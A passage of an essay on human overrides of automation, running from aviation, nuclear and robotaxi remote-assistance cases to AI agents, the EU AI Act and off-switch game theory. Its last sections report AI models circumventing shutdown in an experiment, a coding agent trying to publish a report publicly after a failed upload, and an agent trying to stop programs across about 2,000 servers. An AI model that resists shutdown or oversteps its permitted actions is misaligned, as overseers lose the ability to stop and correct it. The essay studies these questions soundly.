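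The accidents above fit this account well. On the A310, a warning light and a lesson about the clutch would each have made the crash less likely, and the investigators asked for changes to both the aircraft and the training. The Manawanui fits too, because the navy had let officers take charge without finishing the thruster courses.

Strauch worked mainly from cases that went wrong, so his review cannot show how often the same combination does no harm. Identical errors 30 years apart also don't prove that the industry has failed to learn, because if there are many more flights now, the rate of such errors could have dropped a great deal while a few still happen. Strauch acknowledges that his idea is hard to test with realistic equipment and representative operators, and suggests observing people at work instead.

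### When the drill comes without warning

Investigators recommend more training after almost every accident. In 2013, Stephen Casner and colleagues gave a reason to doubt that this would prevent bad and missed overrides, even if a lack of training causes them. Their evidence came from people who were already well trained.

In one simulator study, 18 airline pilots faced three emergencies that pilots have to practise at every periodic check. Each pilot met the emergencies both at the point where a training session normally introduces them and at times when the pilot had no reason to expect them. The pilots responded correctly and much alike when the emergencies came at the usual point, but their responses were less appropriate and varied widely when the same emergencies came unexpectedly.

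Casner and colleagues think that routine training teaches pilots to carry out a response but not to recognise when they need it. A pilot who knows that the next exercise is an engine failure doesn't have to recognise it, which is the hardest part of the task. Their sample was small, and some of the difference may come from surprise itself, which no course can remove entirely. Still, these were professionals with drilled responses, and a person who has taken one short course is unlikely to do better.

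HEART's multipliers, though only expert judgements, likewise treat an unfamiliar situation as much more harmful than inexperience.

Casner and colleagues' finding counts more against predictable training than against training in general. In 2018 Annemarie Landman and colleagues had 20 pilots practise handling faults on an aircraft type that most of them did not know well. Half practised in a predictable order. The other half met the faults in varied and unpredictable ways, and took longer to identify them during practice. In a later surprise test, the second group understood the problem better and flew better. With ten pilots in each group, the size of the benefit is uncertain, and nobody tested the pilots again months later.

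Bainbridge pointed out in 1983 that an instructor cannot program a simulator with a fault that nobody has thought of. Varied practice may help people with surprising versions of known faults, but it is much less certain that it helps with unknown ones.

General habits, such as following the diagnostic rules that helped Shepherd's trainees with new faults, may transfer best. In three of the four main accidents above, one step would have helped without the operator knowing the cause. The Aeroflot pilots could have pressed the autopilot's disconnect button, the McCain's helmsman could have asked which console had the steering, and the Manawanui's officer could have switched to manual. Such habits are easy to teach, and an instructor can test them with faults the trainees have never seen.

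Someone who switches off the automation whenever something looks strange will sometimes do so when it is working correctly, and will then have to control the system by hand. That is reasonable on a ship in slow water with an officer who can steer, but it would be a poor habit for a passenger relying on Garmin Autoland.

### The untrained people nobody hears about

All this evidence comes from accidents and experiments, so it is a poor guide to how often untrained people take control and do no harm. On Aeroflot 593, for example, the relief captain's daughter sat in the left seat for seven and a half minutes before her brother did. Her father showed her the same turn he later showed her brother, she applied at most 2–4 kg of force to the wheel, and the aircraft returned to its course. Investigators would not have learned of this if both children had then gone back to the cabin.

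Dramatic successes attract news coverage that can make untrained operators seem more capable than they usually are. In May 2022 the pilot of a small Cessna became ill over Florida, and a passenger who had never flown an aircraft landed it at Palm Beach with an air traffic controller talking him through it. News organisations around the world covered the landing. It shows that an untrained person can succeed with good advice, but, like a crash, it is a poor guide to the average result.

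Better figures may be possible for some systems. The Aeroflot investigators worked out the force on the control wheels from a mismatch between the left and right ailerons in the flight recorder data. An airline could search data from its ordinary flights for the same mismatch and count how often someone pushes against an autopilot without any consequence. Most of those cases would involve trained pilots, though, because other people seldom get near the controls.

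Cars are a better place to study untrained operators, since every buyer of a new automated model starts as a beginner. A manufacturer could log each override from the first day, replay it as Waymo did with its test drivers, and compare a driver's first week with the tenth. If false overrides fell sharply without any course, experience alone would be teaching drivers much of what training would. If false overrides stayed level while drivers corrected fewer real errors, the drivers would be learning to trust the car without learning how it fails.

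## Whether a second person or the machine should check an override

Besides training, another protection against bad overrides is a check by a second person or the machine before the override takes effect. A check can stop a mistaken override, but it takes time and may also stop a correct one.

In the earlier invented example, where a false override does as much harm as a correct one prevents, a person corrected 90 errors and made 198 false overrides. If a second person had to approve every override, and refused 70% of the false ones and 10% of the correct ones, 81 corrected errors and about 59 false overrides would remain. Overrides would then prevent more harm than they cause. A checker who approves everything only adds delay.

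### A senior operator's approval

Much like pilots, US reactor staff may depart from their rules in an emergency, but a licensed senior operator must approve the departure before anyone acts (10 CFR 50.54(y)). The power comes from 10 CFR 50.54(x), which the NRC added in 1983. It covers departures from a plant's licence conditions and from its technical specifications, which are binding limits on how it runs. The departure must be a reasonable response to an emergency in which public safety needs immediate action, and staff must see no obvious alternative within the licence that would protect people equally well. They do not need the NRC's permission, but they must report the departure within an hour.

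A senior operator is normally in or near the control room, so approval can take seconds. But the check is weak, because the senior operator usually has much the same training as the person asking and looks at the same instruments. The rule also lets a senior operator who thinks of a departure approve it alone, and the override would then be unsupervised in the sense used here.

Approving a plan does not prevent a slip in carrying it out. At Davis-Besse in 1985, an operator had his supervisor's permission to start the pumps but pressed the wrong feedwater buttons.

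### The shift technical advisor

After Three Mile Island, the NRC also required plants to provide a shift technical advisor, someone with an engineering education and training in how the plant behaves when things go wrong. The advisor counsels the shift supervisor but does not work the controls, because the NRC wanted crews to have someone who could focus on understanding an accident while others ran the plant.

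At Davis-Besse in 1985, the advisor was on call and had to reach the control room within ten minutes. In its review of the event under generic issue 125, the NRC notes that no licensed operator, including the supervisor, asked for the advisor's help, and that the emergency was essentially over when he arrived. A ten-minute response time is too long for an advisor to check a decision that the crew has to make within five minutes.

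The NRC considered whether advisors should have to be in the control room or immediately available. A survey a year after the event found only three plants without an advisor on shift, so the staff dealt with those plants individually and dropped the issue. The survey also counted plants where a senior operator on the shift had qualified as the advisor. This puts the expertise in the control room, but the crew can lose a second opinion.

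Even an advisor in the room might not have known that the steam generators were dry. The crew missed this partly because a screen that summarised the plant's condition was out of order, and an advisor would have had to rely on the same gauges as the crew. When the NRC surveyed these screens at six plants in 1985, two did not work and three were often unavailable. Some gave potentially misleading information. Two people reading the same misleading screen can easily agree and become more confident in a mistake.

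### How much a second opinion adds

Swain and Guttmann's handbook, the source of the earlier diagnosis figures, gives formulas for the chance that the second person fails after the first has failed. The result depends on N, the chance that the second person would fail at the task when working alone, and on how closely the two people are linked, which the analyst has to judge.

| Dependence between the two people | Chance that the second fails after the first has | Value if N = 1% |
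|---|---|---|
| None | N | 1% |
| Low | (1 + 19N) / 20 | 6% |
| Moderate | (1 + 6N) / 7 | 15% |
| High | (1 + N) / 2 | 50% |
| Complete | 1 | 100% |

If two people each fail 1% of the time and judge independently, both fail once in 10,000 occasions. With moderate dependence between them, both fail about 15 times in 10,000. The formulas for dependence come from expert judgement, but they show why adding a second person seldom reduces failures by a factor of a hundred.

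At Davis-Besse in 1977, none of the five licensed operators objected when the crew stopped the injection. All five had learned the same rule about the pressuriser, so their judgements were close to completely dependent. To be helpful, a second person may need different knowledge, different instruments or less to do. On the flight before the first 737 MAX accident, for example, an off-duty pilot in the cockpit's spare seat reportedly helped the crew find the right switches.

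### Permits for switching off a safety system

Some overrides are planned hours ahead, which leaves time for a thorough check. For example, a technician may need to test a pressure sensor that shuts down a furnace if the reading falls too low. The technician has to bypass the sensor to avoid a false shutdown, and this leaves the furnace without that protection.

Many plants require a written permit to bypass a safety function. The technician states which function will be off, why, and for how long. Someone else approves the request and decides what will protect the furnace in the meantime, such as an operator who watches a second gauge. IEC 61511, the international standard for safety systems in process plants, also calls for a log of bypasses, an indication that a bypass is active, and a limit on how long it may last.

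The time limit matters because the risk grows with every hour the bypass stays in place. If the furnace needs the safety function about once a year, the chance of needing it during an eight-hour bypass is about 0.1%. If someone forgets the bypass and leaves it on for 30 days, the chance rises to about 8%.

A permit can fail when its contents don't reach the people who need them. In July 1988, day-shift workers on the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea removed a pump's pressure safety valve for maintenance and covered the opening with a plate. They had a permit, but the night shift did not know the valve was missing and started the pump after another pump broke down. A public inquiry concluded that a leak from the plate probably caused the first explosion in the disaster, which killed 167 people.

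Permits are of little use in a sudden emergency, when nobody has time to fill one in. A log alone is even less useful, because a manager who reads it the next morning is too late to stop the override and can only improve later decisions.

### Advice that a car can reject

The machine can also do the checking. In the 1985 event at Davis-Besse, the relief valve opened for a third time and did not close promptly. An operator saw a steady pressure reading and assumed that the valve had closed. He did not look at the indicator light on the wall, but he shut the block valve as a precaution. NRC staff later considered whether equipment should shut the block valve automatically in such cases. They decided it was unnecessary, partly because a false signal could close the valve when the reactor needed it open.

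Driverless cars rely on a more demanding machine check, in which the car can evaluate a person's advice before acting on it. When a car cannot proceed or its software is uncertain, it can contact a person in an office. With remote assistance, that person gives information or advice while the car keeps driving itself. Teleoperation doesn't allow the same check, because the person steers, brakes and accelerates.

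In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts sent seven companies questions about remote staff. Interiano (2026) writes in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* that staff at Aurora, a driverless-truck company, can only offer information or advice, and that the truck acts on it only if it can find a safe way to do so. May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Waymo and Zoox described similar arrangements. At Motional, for example, the car stops and proposes a plan. The remote agent can approve it or suggest another route, and the car checks its surroundings again before it moves.

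In an example from Waymo's reply, an agent suggested a path around an obstacle, and the car waited because a cyclist was about to enter that path. The car's own sensors could detect the cyclist regardless of the agent's suggestion. The car's check on the agent is weaker when the car asks for help because it cannot interpret its sensor data.

### The school bus in Austin

On the morning of 12 January 2026, a school bus in Austin, Texas, stopped to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms out. Texas law required other drivers to stop. According to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), an empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three other cars then drove past the bus.

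The Waymo car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car passed before an agent in Novi, Michigan, replied "No". The Waymo car then drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out, and the car behind followed. Six vehicles in all passed the bus without a crash, and nobody at Waymo was involved in five of those passes.

The agent released a car from a justified hold. No second person seems to have checked the agent's answer before it took effect, and the car did not reject it. Waymo's reply to Markey, dated about a month later, describes a system that refuses unsafe path suggestions. A wrong answer about the bus may be harder for the car to refuse than an unsafe path, because checking the answer would require the same fact the car had requested.

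The NTSB has not determined why the agent said "No" or why the car accepted the answer. Its preliminary report does not describe what the agent could see. Four cars had already driven past the bus when the agent replied, which might have made the scene look normal, but that is a guess. The investigation could take 12 to 14 months, according to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, the safety researcher Koopman expected it to take 12 to 24 months. No final report appears to have come out by November 2026.

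The agent may not be the whole explanation, because Waymo already had a software problem with school buses. In December 2025 it recalled more than 3,000 cars over a defect that could make them pass a stopped school bus after slowing or stopping. Waymo said it had finished installing the fix in November, two months before the Austin event. *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (Reuters, in Claims Journal, 2026) describes a new inquiry by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, into whether the fix was adequate. Most of the violations NHTSA identified happened after Waymo said the fix was complete. Waymo's chief safety officer told CBS News that the company's cars do better around school buses than human drivers, but Koopman roughly estimates that they commit perhaps ten times as many violations.

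Nobody has published how many of the other violations followed an answer from a remote agent. Waymo could test whether the agent's answer affected this violation by replaying the recorded scene, once with the answer "Yes" and once with no answer. If the car drove past the bus in both replays, a better human answer would not have prevented the violation.

Remote staff also help in ways that a count of violations doesn't measure. After a Waymo car hit a child in Santa Monica, California, in January 2026, an agent called the emergency services and later directed the car out of the traffic lane, according to Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026). The child reported minor injuries.

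### Tesla's remote drivers

Tesla is the only one of the seven companies to say that its staff may drive cars remotely on the road. In its reply, Tesla calls this a last resort for moving a car stuck in a bad position. The operator can start only when the car is stationary and the connection is good, and software limits the speed to 10 mph. Waymo has a much narrower tool that lets an agent prompt a stopped car to move off a fast road at 2 mph with its steering at fixed angles. Waymo says nobody has used it outside training.

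NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* requires companies to report certain crashes of automated cars to the government. Tesla's filings describe five crashes that happened while a remote operator was driving.

| Date and place | Reported speed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025, Austin | 8 mph | Mounted a kerb and hit a metal fence |
| January 2026, Austin | 9 mph | Hit a barricade at a construction site |
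| May 2026, Houston | 2 mph | Hit a hidden tree stump on a grassy slope |
| August 2026, Dallas | About 0.4 mph | Hit a parked SUV while squeezing past it |
| August 2026, Austin | About 1 mph | Hit a dumpster in an alley |

Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026) quotes the filing on the tree stump, which reports minor damage and no injuries. UA.News' *Five Tesla crashes recorded in the US during remote control* relays Electrek's later account of the two August crashes, which damaged only property and happened with nobody in the car. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* reports that the car carried a safety monitor but no passengers in the first two crashes.

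In late November, the count was still five of the 43 robotaxi crashes that Tesla had reported, according to *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026). In four of the five, the car had stopped or could not proceed before the operator took over. Tesla had not marked two of the five as remote driving in the form's driver field, so a search of that field alone would have missed them.

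Every remote intervention in these filings ended in a crash, because Tesla files a report only when there is a crash. Tesla does not disclose how often its staff drive cars remotely, so the crash rate cannot be calculated from the public record. Five crashes would be 1% of 500 remote sessions but 0.01% of 50,000.

Motorhead found no remote driver in more than 2,700 crash reports from Waymo and Zoox. This is weak evidence that remote assistance is safer, because staff at those companies don't drive remotely. A count of crashes would also miss the wrong answer in Austin, which didn't cause one.

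Tesla's speed limit is a different kind of machine check because it reduces the harm from an operator's mistake without judging whether the operator is right. The energy of a moving car grows with the square of its speed, so a crash at 9 mph involves about 20 times as much energy as one at 2 mph. A limit of 2 mph would have made the two fastest crashes much gentler, though operators would have needed longer to move a car out of danger.

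### What the companies told Senator Markey

None of the seven companies would disclose how often staff intervene, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from Senator Edward J. Markey's office. Several called the figures confidential business information. May Mobility added that companies do not measure interventions in a standard way, so comparisons could mislead. Waymo argued that the raw number of requests is uninformative because its cars resolve the vast majority before an agent answers.

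Waymo has a point about raw requests, but it could publish the number of answers its cars used. Other figures in Waymo's reply give only a loose upper limit on human involvement. About 70 agents are on duty at any time, which makes 11,760 agent-hours a week, and the cars complete more than 400,000 paid trips in that time. The agents have an average of at most about 106 seconds per trip, including time spent waiting for requests. That could cover several short answers on every trip or one long answer on a few trips.

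Markey's office also criticised where remote staff work and what licences they hold. Waymo is the only one of the seven with agents overseas. About half of its agents are in the Philippines, where they need a Philippine driving licence but not a US one. Waymo answered that it trains them on local road rules, retrains all agents every six months and gives the most complex emergencies only to staff in the United States.

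The agent who gave the wrong answer in the Austin case was in Michigan, so overseas staffing does not explain that error. The NTSB has not said what licence the agent held. A US licence might matter more when an agent has to know a local rule than when the agent has to see whether a bus has its lights on. Counting the wrong answers from each location to the same type of question would show whether the senator's concern is justified.

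Latency, the delay in sending information between the car and the person, also varied. Waymo's typical one-way delay was 150 milliseconds for US centres and 250 for the Philippines. Nuro reported 200 milliseconds. At Motional, information took 300 milliseconds to reach the agent and 80 to return. May Mobility reported a usual latency of 100–140 milliseconds and a worst case of 500. Aurora and Tesla gave no figures. Markey's office cites research suggesting that 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but found no research or federal standard for remote assistance.

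The companies' main answer is that a self-driving car does not need help within a fraction of a second. This is convincing for most remote assistance. During a 300-millisecond delay, a car under remote control at 10 mph travels about 1.3 metres, which could be enough to hit a fence. A car already waiting beside a school bus does not move during the delay. The picture could still be out of date if the bus had just extended its stop arms, but an ordinary delay probably does not explain the Austin error.

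Markey's office treats the Austin event as a reason to doubt the companies' claim that their cars ignore dangerous advice. The doubt is reasonable because one accepted mistake proves that the check can fail, but knowing how often it fails would require a count of both accepted and rejected mistakes.

### Four ways to catch a wrong answer

One possible remedy for errors like the one in Austin is for the company to send important questions to a second agent and let the car move only if both agree. The two would probably look at the same images and could easily make the same mistake, but hiding the first answer from the second agent would make their judgements more independent. A second check takes more staff time and lengthens waits, so it suits rare questions with serious consequences better than questions like whether a passenger has left a bag behind.

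Agents might also make fewer mistakes if they saw better evidence. Zoox says its staff can see and hear what the car does, and can see its planned actions. For a school bus, the screen could show a close view of the lights and stop arms over several seconds, since a flashing light may be dark in a single image. The agent could also have to describe the lights before seeing how the car classified them. The luggage-screening experiment described earlier supports that order. Waymo judges its agents partly on how quickly they handle requests, which could undo the benefit if it discouraged them from checking the evidence again.

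A car could also reject an answer that conflicts with its own sensors. How firmly it should reject the answer depends on how sure it was before asking. Suppose, for illustration, that agents answer correctly 98% of the time, whether the signals are on or off.

| Car's estimate that the signals are on, before asking | Chance that they are on after the agent says "No" |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2% |
| 90% | 16% |
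| 99% | 67% |

At 90%, a "No" from a very accurate agent still leaves about a one in six chance that children are getting on the bus. Driving on would be reckless, so the car should stay put and ask someone else. These figures assume that the car's estimates are reliable and that its errors are independent of the agent's. If the same dirty camera lens misleads both, a "No" is weaker evidence than the table suggests. A car that gives its sensors too much weight also loses the benefit of help when they are wrong, as when a driver has parked an empty bus and left its lights on.

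The simplest remedy is for the car to stay stopped until the bus turns off its signals, whatever the agent answers. Children usually board within a minute or two, and a needless wait does little harm compared with hitting a child. This remedy works when the reason for stopping will end by itself. It works badly for a car stuck behind a lorry that will not move for hours, and it can be dangerous if the car is blocking a fire engine or has stopped in a fast lane. If remote staff cannot resolve a problem, Motional's cars stay safely stopped, and the company may send someone to the car.

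For school buses, staying stopped seems best on present evidence, and the car would need a human answer only if the wait became unusually long. This would not depend on the agent's attention, though the car would still have to recognise when the bus's signals were off. At blocked roads and construction sites, it seems more useful for the car to refuse advice that conflicts with its sensors, because it can often detect an obstacle in a suggested path. The case for a second agent is strongest where a mistake could be irreversible and the car cannot use its sensors to check the advice.

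### The data that would rank the remedies

Companies already record much of what a fair comparison would need. Waymo logs every interaction between an agent and a car, Aurora records its sessions, and May Mobility turns poorly handled sessions into simulations for training. TÜV SÜD, a certification company, audited Waymo's remote assistance programme in 2025, but Waymo's description of the audit covers training and procedures and gives no rate of wrong answers.

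For each question a car asks an agent, researchers would need the car's estimate before asking, the images on the agent's screen, the agent's answer, the delay and what the car did next. They would also need an independent record of what happened. Austin's school buses provide one, because their cameras record vehicles passing the stop arms. The NTSB used such video to reconstruct the January event. Reviewers should check correct decisions to wait as well as violations, because otherwise they could not count the cars that a remedy would delay unnecessarily.

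A company could then give the same recorded questions to other agents who did not know the outcome. Some would answer alone and some in pairs, with different versions of the screen assigned at random. The share of cases in which both members of a pair made the same mistake would replace the guess about how much their errors depend on each other. Engineers could also replay the car's software with stricter rules for refusing advice and count how many wrong and right answers it rejected.

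Measuring a rare error rate takes a large sample. If agents judged 3,000 active school buses without a mistake, statisticians could be about 95% confident that the true error rate was below one in 1,000. Waiting for that many difficult cases in one city could take a long time, but a company could mix old recordings with known answers into its agents' normal work. If the agents could not tell which questions were tests, the results would also show how carefully they look on an ordinary shift.

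## What this means for supervising AI controllers and agents

An AI agent is a program that uses an AI model to choose its own steps towards a goal. If a programmer asks a coding agent to fix a bug, the agent may search files, edit them, run tests and try again. The programmer supervises it much as an operator supervises an automated controller, by approving steps, interrupting or taking over.

Findings about people's limits as supervisors should mostly apply to AI controllers and agents, since watching software is no easier than watching a reactor. Kahn and colleagues use the term automation bias for relying too much on an automated system, sometimes despite contrary evidence. One of their examples is the UK Post Office, where 736 people who ran branches were wrongfully prosecuted because the Post Office trusted a faulty accounting system over their word. Nobody there had to decide in seconds,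 so time pressure can't explain the mistake.

### Where the comparison with cockpits breaks down

An airliner has a tested safe operating envelope, but nobody has certified one for a general-purpose agent. Such an envelope would be hard to define because the same command can be harmless in one place and disastrous in another. For example, a command to upload code is routine when the destination is a company's private storage, but it leaks the code if the destination is a public site.

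Agents also often work without a fixed procedure. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a case inside the company involving its coding agent, Claude Code. After failing to upload a report to an internal drive, the agent tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site, but an automatic check blocked the attempt. The agent's supervisor could only judge whether the user wanted this step, whereas a reactor supervisor could have checked it against a written procedure.

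The ratio of people to machines also differs, since several operators run one reactor, while one programmer can have several agents working at once. A single command can also have widespread effects. In another case at Anthropic, the agent tried to stop programs in about 2,000 places on the company's servers.

Finally, a software update can change an agent overnight. Airlines retrain pilots for a new type of aircraft, but software companies mostly send updates without retraining users. Kahn and colleagues describe how Tesla owners received new driver-assistance features this way, with written notes and no test. They recommend qualification standards for how well users understand such systems.

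People supervising an agent have some advantages over a pilot. Programmers can let an agent work on a copy, undo most edits to code and keep an exact record of every command. A pilot can't try out a manoeuvre on a copy of the aircraft. These advantages disappear when the agent sends an email, deletes the only copy of something or publishes a secret.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act sets requirements for "high-risk" AI systems, including those used to choose job applicants, assess people's credit and protect the supply of water or electricity. A coding agent is not high-risk merely because it writes software. Cars and aircraft mostly fall under their own safety laws.

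Article 14 requires the companies that build high-risk systems to make human oversight possible. According to the text on activeMind.legal, overseers must be able to interpret the system's output, disregard, override or reverse it, and stop the system with a button or similar procedure that brings it to "a halt in a safe state". The safe state matters for agents because stopping one halfway through moving a database could leave the data in a worse state than if the agent had finished or never started.

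Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, according to Compliance Kit's *Human Oversight (Article 14 EU AI Act)*. Giving an untrained reviewer a stop button would therefore not meet this requirement.

For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, *Article 14* also bars the user from acting on a match until at least two qualified people have separately confirmed it. There are some exceptions for policing and border control. As with two reactor operators, the value of this check depends on how independently they judge.

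Most of these duties would have applied from 2 August 2026, but a set of amendments called the Digital Omnibus took effect six days earlier and postponed them. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as hiring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products with their own safety rules, such as lifts.

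### Can people do what the law asks?

In 2022, Ben Green, a researcher on technology and public policy, reviewed 41 policies that call for human oversight of algorithms in government. He argued that people mostly cannot do the job these policies give them, because they struggle to judge when an algorithm is wrong and often override it when it is right. He also thought that the policies do harm, since an agency can defend a flawed algorithm by pointing to the human who checks it and then blame that person when the algorithm fails.

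His evidence came mainly from algorithms that advise officials, such as those that predict whether a defendant will reoffend, so it may not apply closely to agents. But other research supports his view. Article 14 calls for overseers to remain aware of automation bias, yet in 2010 Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey concluded from a review of experiments that neither training nor instructions can prevent it. A critic quoted in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* complains that too many people see oversight as a panacea.

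Defenders of the rules can answer that the Act also requires high-risk systems to be accurate and robust, and to keep logs, so it does not rely on oversight alone. Without Articles 14 and 26, a company could sell a system with no way to stop it, and an employer could assign oversight to someone with no training or punish an employee for overruling the machine. The legal scholar Johann Laux argued in 2023 that good institutions can make oversight more effective, for example by checking the overseers.

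Johnsen and Park (2025), in *Meaningful human control in digitalization, automation/AI, and remote oversight*, take a position between these. They think "meaningful human control" is a more useful goal than oversight because it covers the system's design, the workload and the organisation as well as the person watching.

Green's argument is most convincing when a human reviewer is the only protection against a bad system. He proposes that agencies show that a form of oversight works before they depend on it. The AI Act could move toward this while keeping the right to override. Regulators could ask companies how many planted errors their overseers catch and how many correct outputs they reject.

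### The off-switch game

A legal right to stop an agent is worth little if the agent can disable its off switch. Many goals could give it a reason to do so, since it cannot finish its task once someone switches it off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses a simple game to study when a robot would have a reason not to disable its off switch.

A robot aims to get the best result for a person, but it isn't certain how good an action it is considering would be for them. It can act immediately without consulting the person, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the person either lets it go ahead or switches it off.

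Suppose the robot estimates a 90% chance that the action is worth +1 to the person and a 10% chance that it is worth −2. The person knows which it is but chooses wrongly with probability *e*, whether the action is good or bad.

| Robot's choice | If the action is good (90%) | If the action is bad (10%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | +1 | −2 | 0.7 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
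| Wait for a person who never errs | +1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Wait for a person who errs at rate *e* | 1 − *e* | −2*e* | 0.9 − 1.1*e* |

If the supervisor is perfect, waiting for their decision is better than acting at once because they stop only the bad actions. With an imperfect supervisor, waiting is better only if 0.9 − 1.1*e* is more than 0.7, which requires *e* to be below about 18%. This is the expected-value test for overrides, applied to the machine's choice between waiting and acting.

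The more confident the robot is, the better the supervisor has to be. If it put the chance of a bad action at only 1%, waiting would be worthwhile only if *e* were below about 2%. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore recommend building machines that are suitably uncertain about what people want, but warn that a machine that is far too uncertain is not much use.

They also give a case where deferring would be wrong, in which a driverless car is taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car's task is clear and the toddler is a very poor judge of its driving, so showing the child a big red off switch would be irresponsible. Garmin had a similar reason for keeping passengers' hands away from the autopilot's disconnect button.

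The original paper assumes that people err mostly when little is at stake. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the result to any pattern of human error and any beliefs the robot might hold. This is useful because people sometimes make mistakes on important decisions too.

### Why keep a switch when the sums favour the machine

The machine's own estimate of 0.7 may be wrong, so the example does not prove that the machine should ignore a supervisor who errs 25% of the time, even if it seems to. The next table shows what happens if the machine underestimates the danger and the supervisor errs 10% of the time.

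| | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Machine's estimate: 1% chance of losing 2 | 0.97 | 0.89 |
| If the true chance of losing 2 is 10% | 0.70 | 0.79 |
| If there is a 10% chance of losing 20 | −1.10 | 0.61 |

The machine's estimates imply that it should bypass the person. Doing so makes the result worse in both of the other cases, and in the last it turns a gain into a loss. Repeating the calculation with the same wrong numbers would not reveal this. A designer who worries about such mistakes has a reason to keep the switch even when the machine's estimates imply that it should be removed.

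Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) proved in *Should Robots be Obedient?* that if people sometimes give bad orders, a robot with a correct model of what they want does better by working out their preferences than by obeying every order. But in simulations, a robot whose model left out some of the things the person cared about could do worse than one that simply obeyed.

Milli and colleagues' remedy was a trial period in which the robot obeys its first ten orders and checks whether they fit its model. If they don't, the model is probably missing something, and the robot goes on obeying. In the simulations, this improved the results of robots with incomplete models and barely worsened those of the others. Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves which orders to follow, but that for now designers should "err on the side of obedience".

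Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, objects that a faulty machine may also ignore the order to stop. In his example, there is a 10% chance that a programmer has put a plus sign where a minus sign should be in the machine's goal. In half of those cases, or 5% of the time, the machine takes an action that leaves the person worse off by 50. The average loss is therefore 2.5, while the person can gain at most 2. Adding a stop command does not help if the machine uses its faulty goal to decide whether to obey.

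Carey then makes the machine obey the command automatically, whatever its goal. The person can now gain 0.9 on average, but the loss returns if the machine can avoid the situations in which the button works. He concludes that theorems about deference are "no substitute for a working shutdown button", and that the button should depend on as little of the machine as possible.

Even a machine with the right goal may have a good reason not to wait for human approval. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical assistant that can run code to delete a user's files. The user knows whether the computer runs the old or the new operating system, while the assistant has information about which system the code was written for.

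| | Code for the old system | Code for the new system |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs the old system | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs the new system | −1 | +5 |

All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0. If the assistant always waits, the user does best by approving on the new system and refusing on the old one, for an average of 1. The average rises to 1.75 if the assistant runs old-system code without asking and waits only with new-system code. Giving the user more information does not always help, because in some versions of the game the assistant then waits less often under the best strategy.

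In this example, asking "may I run code for the old system?" would fix the problem, because the user would then know everything. The problem remains when an agent knows far more than it can explain in the time available. Such an agent might be right to go ahead, but an agent that was wrong could also conclude that it was right.

The game also assumes that the machine is trying to serve the person. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) points out that building such a machine is an unsolved problem. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, adds that a machine might not value learning what people want, or might learn the wrong thing. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had already noted that a machine with another source of information could disable the switch, consult that source and decide for itself.

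### Do real agents resist a stop?

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) discusses an experiment in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 AI models a series of maths problems. Partway through, the models learned that asking for the next problem would shut them down. Three of the models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and xAI's Grok 4) got round the shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs.

Clearer instructions greatly reduced the models' resistance to shutdown. When the researchers asked the models to comply with shutdown, the resistance rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. When they said that shutdown took priority over every other instruction, Grok 4's rate fell to 2%. In a later test by researchers at Google DeepMind, explaining how to carry out the shutdown eliminated resistance in three leading models.

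Thorstad thinks this is weak evidence that future agents would resist a stop in a catastrophe. The task was harmless, and most of the 13 models caused little trouble. He also argues that some proposed fixes would make AI systems perform worse. Still, if an unclear instruction can leave an agent running, that is reason enough to design a stop button that cuts off the agent's access or power without needing the agent to cooperate.

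### How people supervise coding agents

The most detailed figures on supervision come from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, which compares new and experienced users of Claude Code. By default, Claude Code used to ask the user to approve each command or file change, but users could let it go ahead without asking. The table gives jc-aiwiki's summary of the figures. A turn is the work the agent does before it hands control back to the user.

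| | New users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which the agent runs without asking for approval | About 20% | More than 40% |
| Turns that the user interrupts | 5% | About 9% |

Experienced users approve less in advance and step in more often once the agent is working. This could be sensible, because a programmer who has seen an agent fail hundreds of times may know when to look closely. It also moves them from doing part of the job to watching it, which Bainbridge warned about.

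The figures can't show which explanation is right. A user may interrupt to prevent a mistake or to change the request, and nobody checked how many interruptions were justified. People who found the agent hard to supervise may also have stopped using it before they became experienced. Among Anthropic's staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session, which could reflect a better agent or less careful supervision.

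Many users have weakened the approval step. By June 2026, almost half of active users of the text-based version of Claude Code had written a rule that let some commands run without a prompt, and nearly all of those rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all permission checks off. In *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Anthropic blames "approval fatigue", in which people who click "approve" all day stop paying attention.

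### Catching a dangerous command

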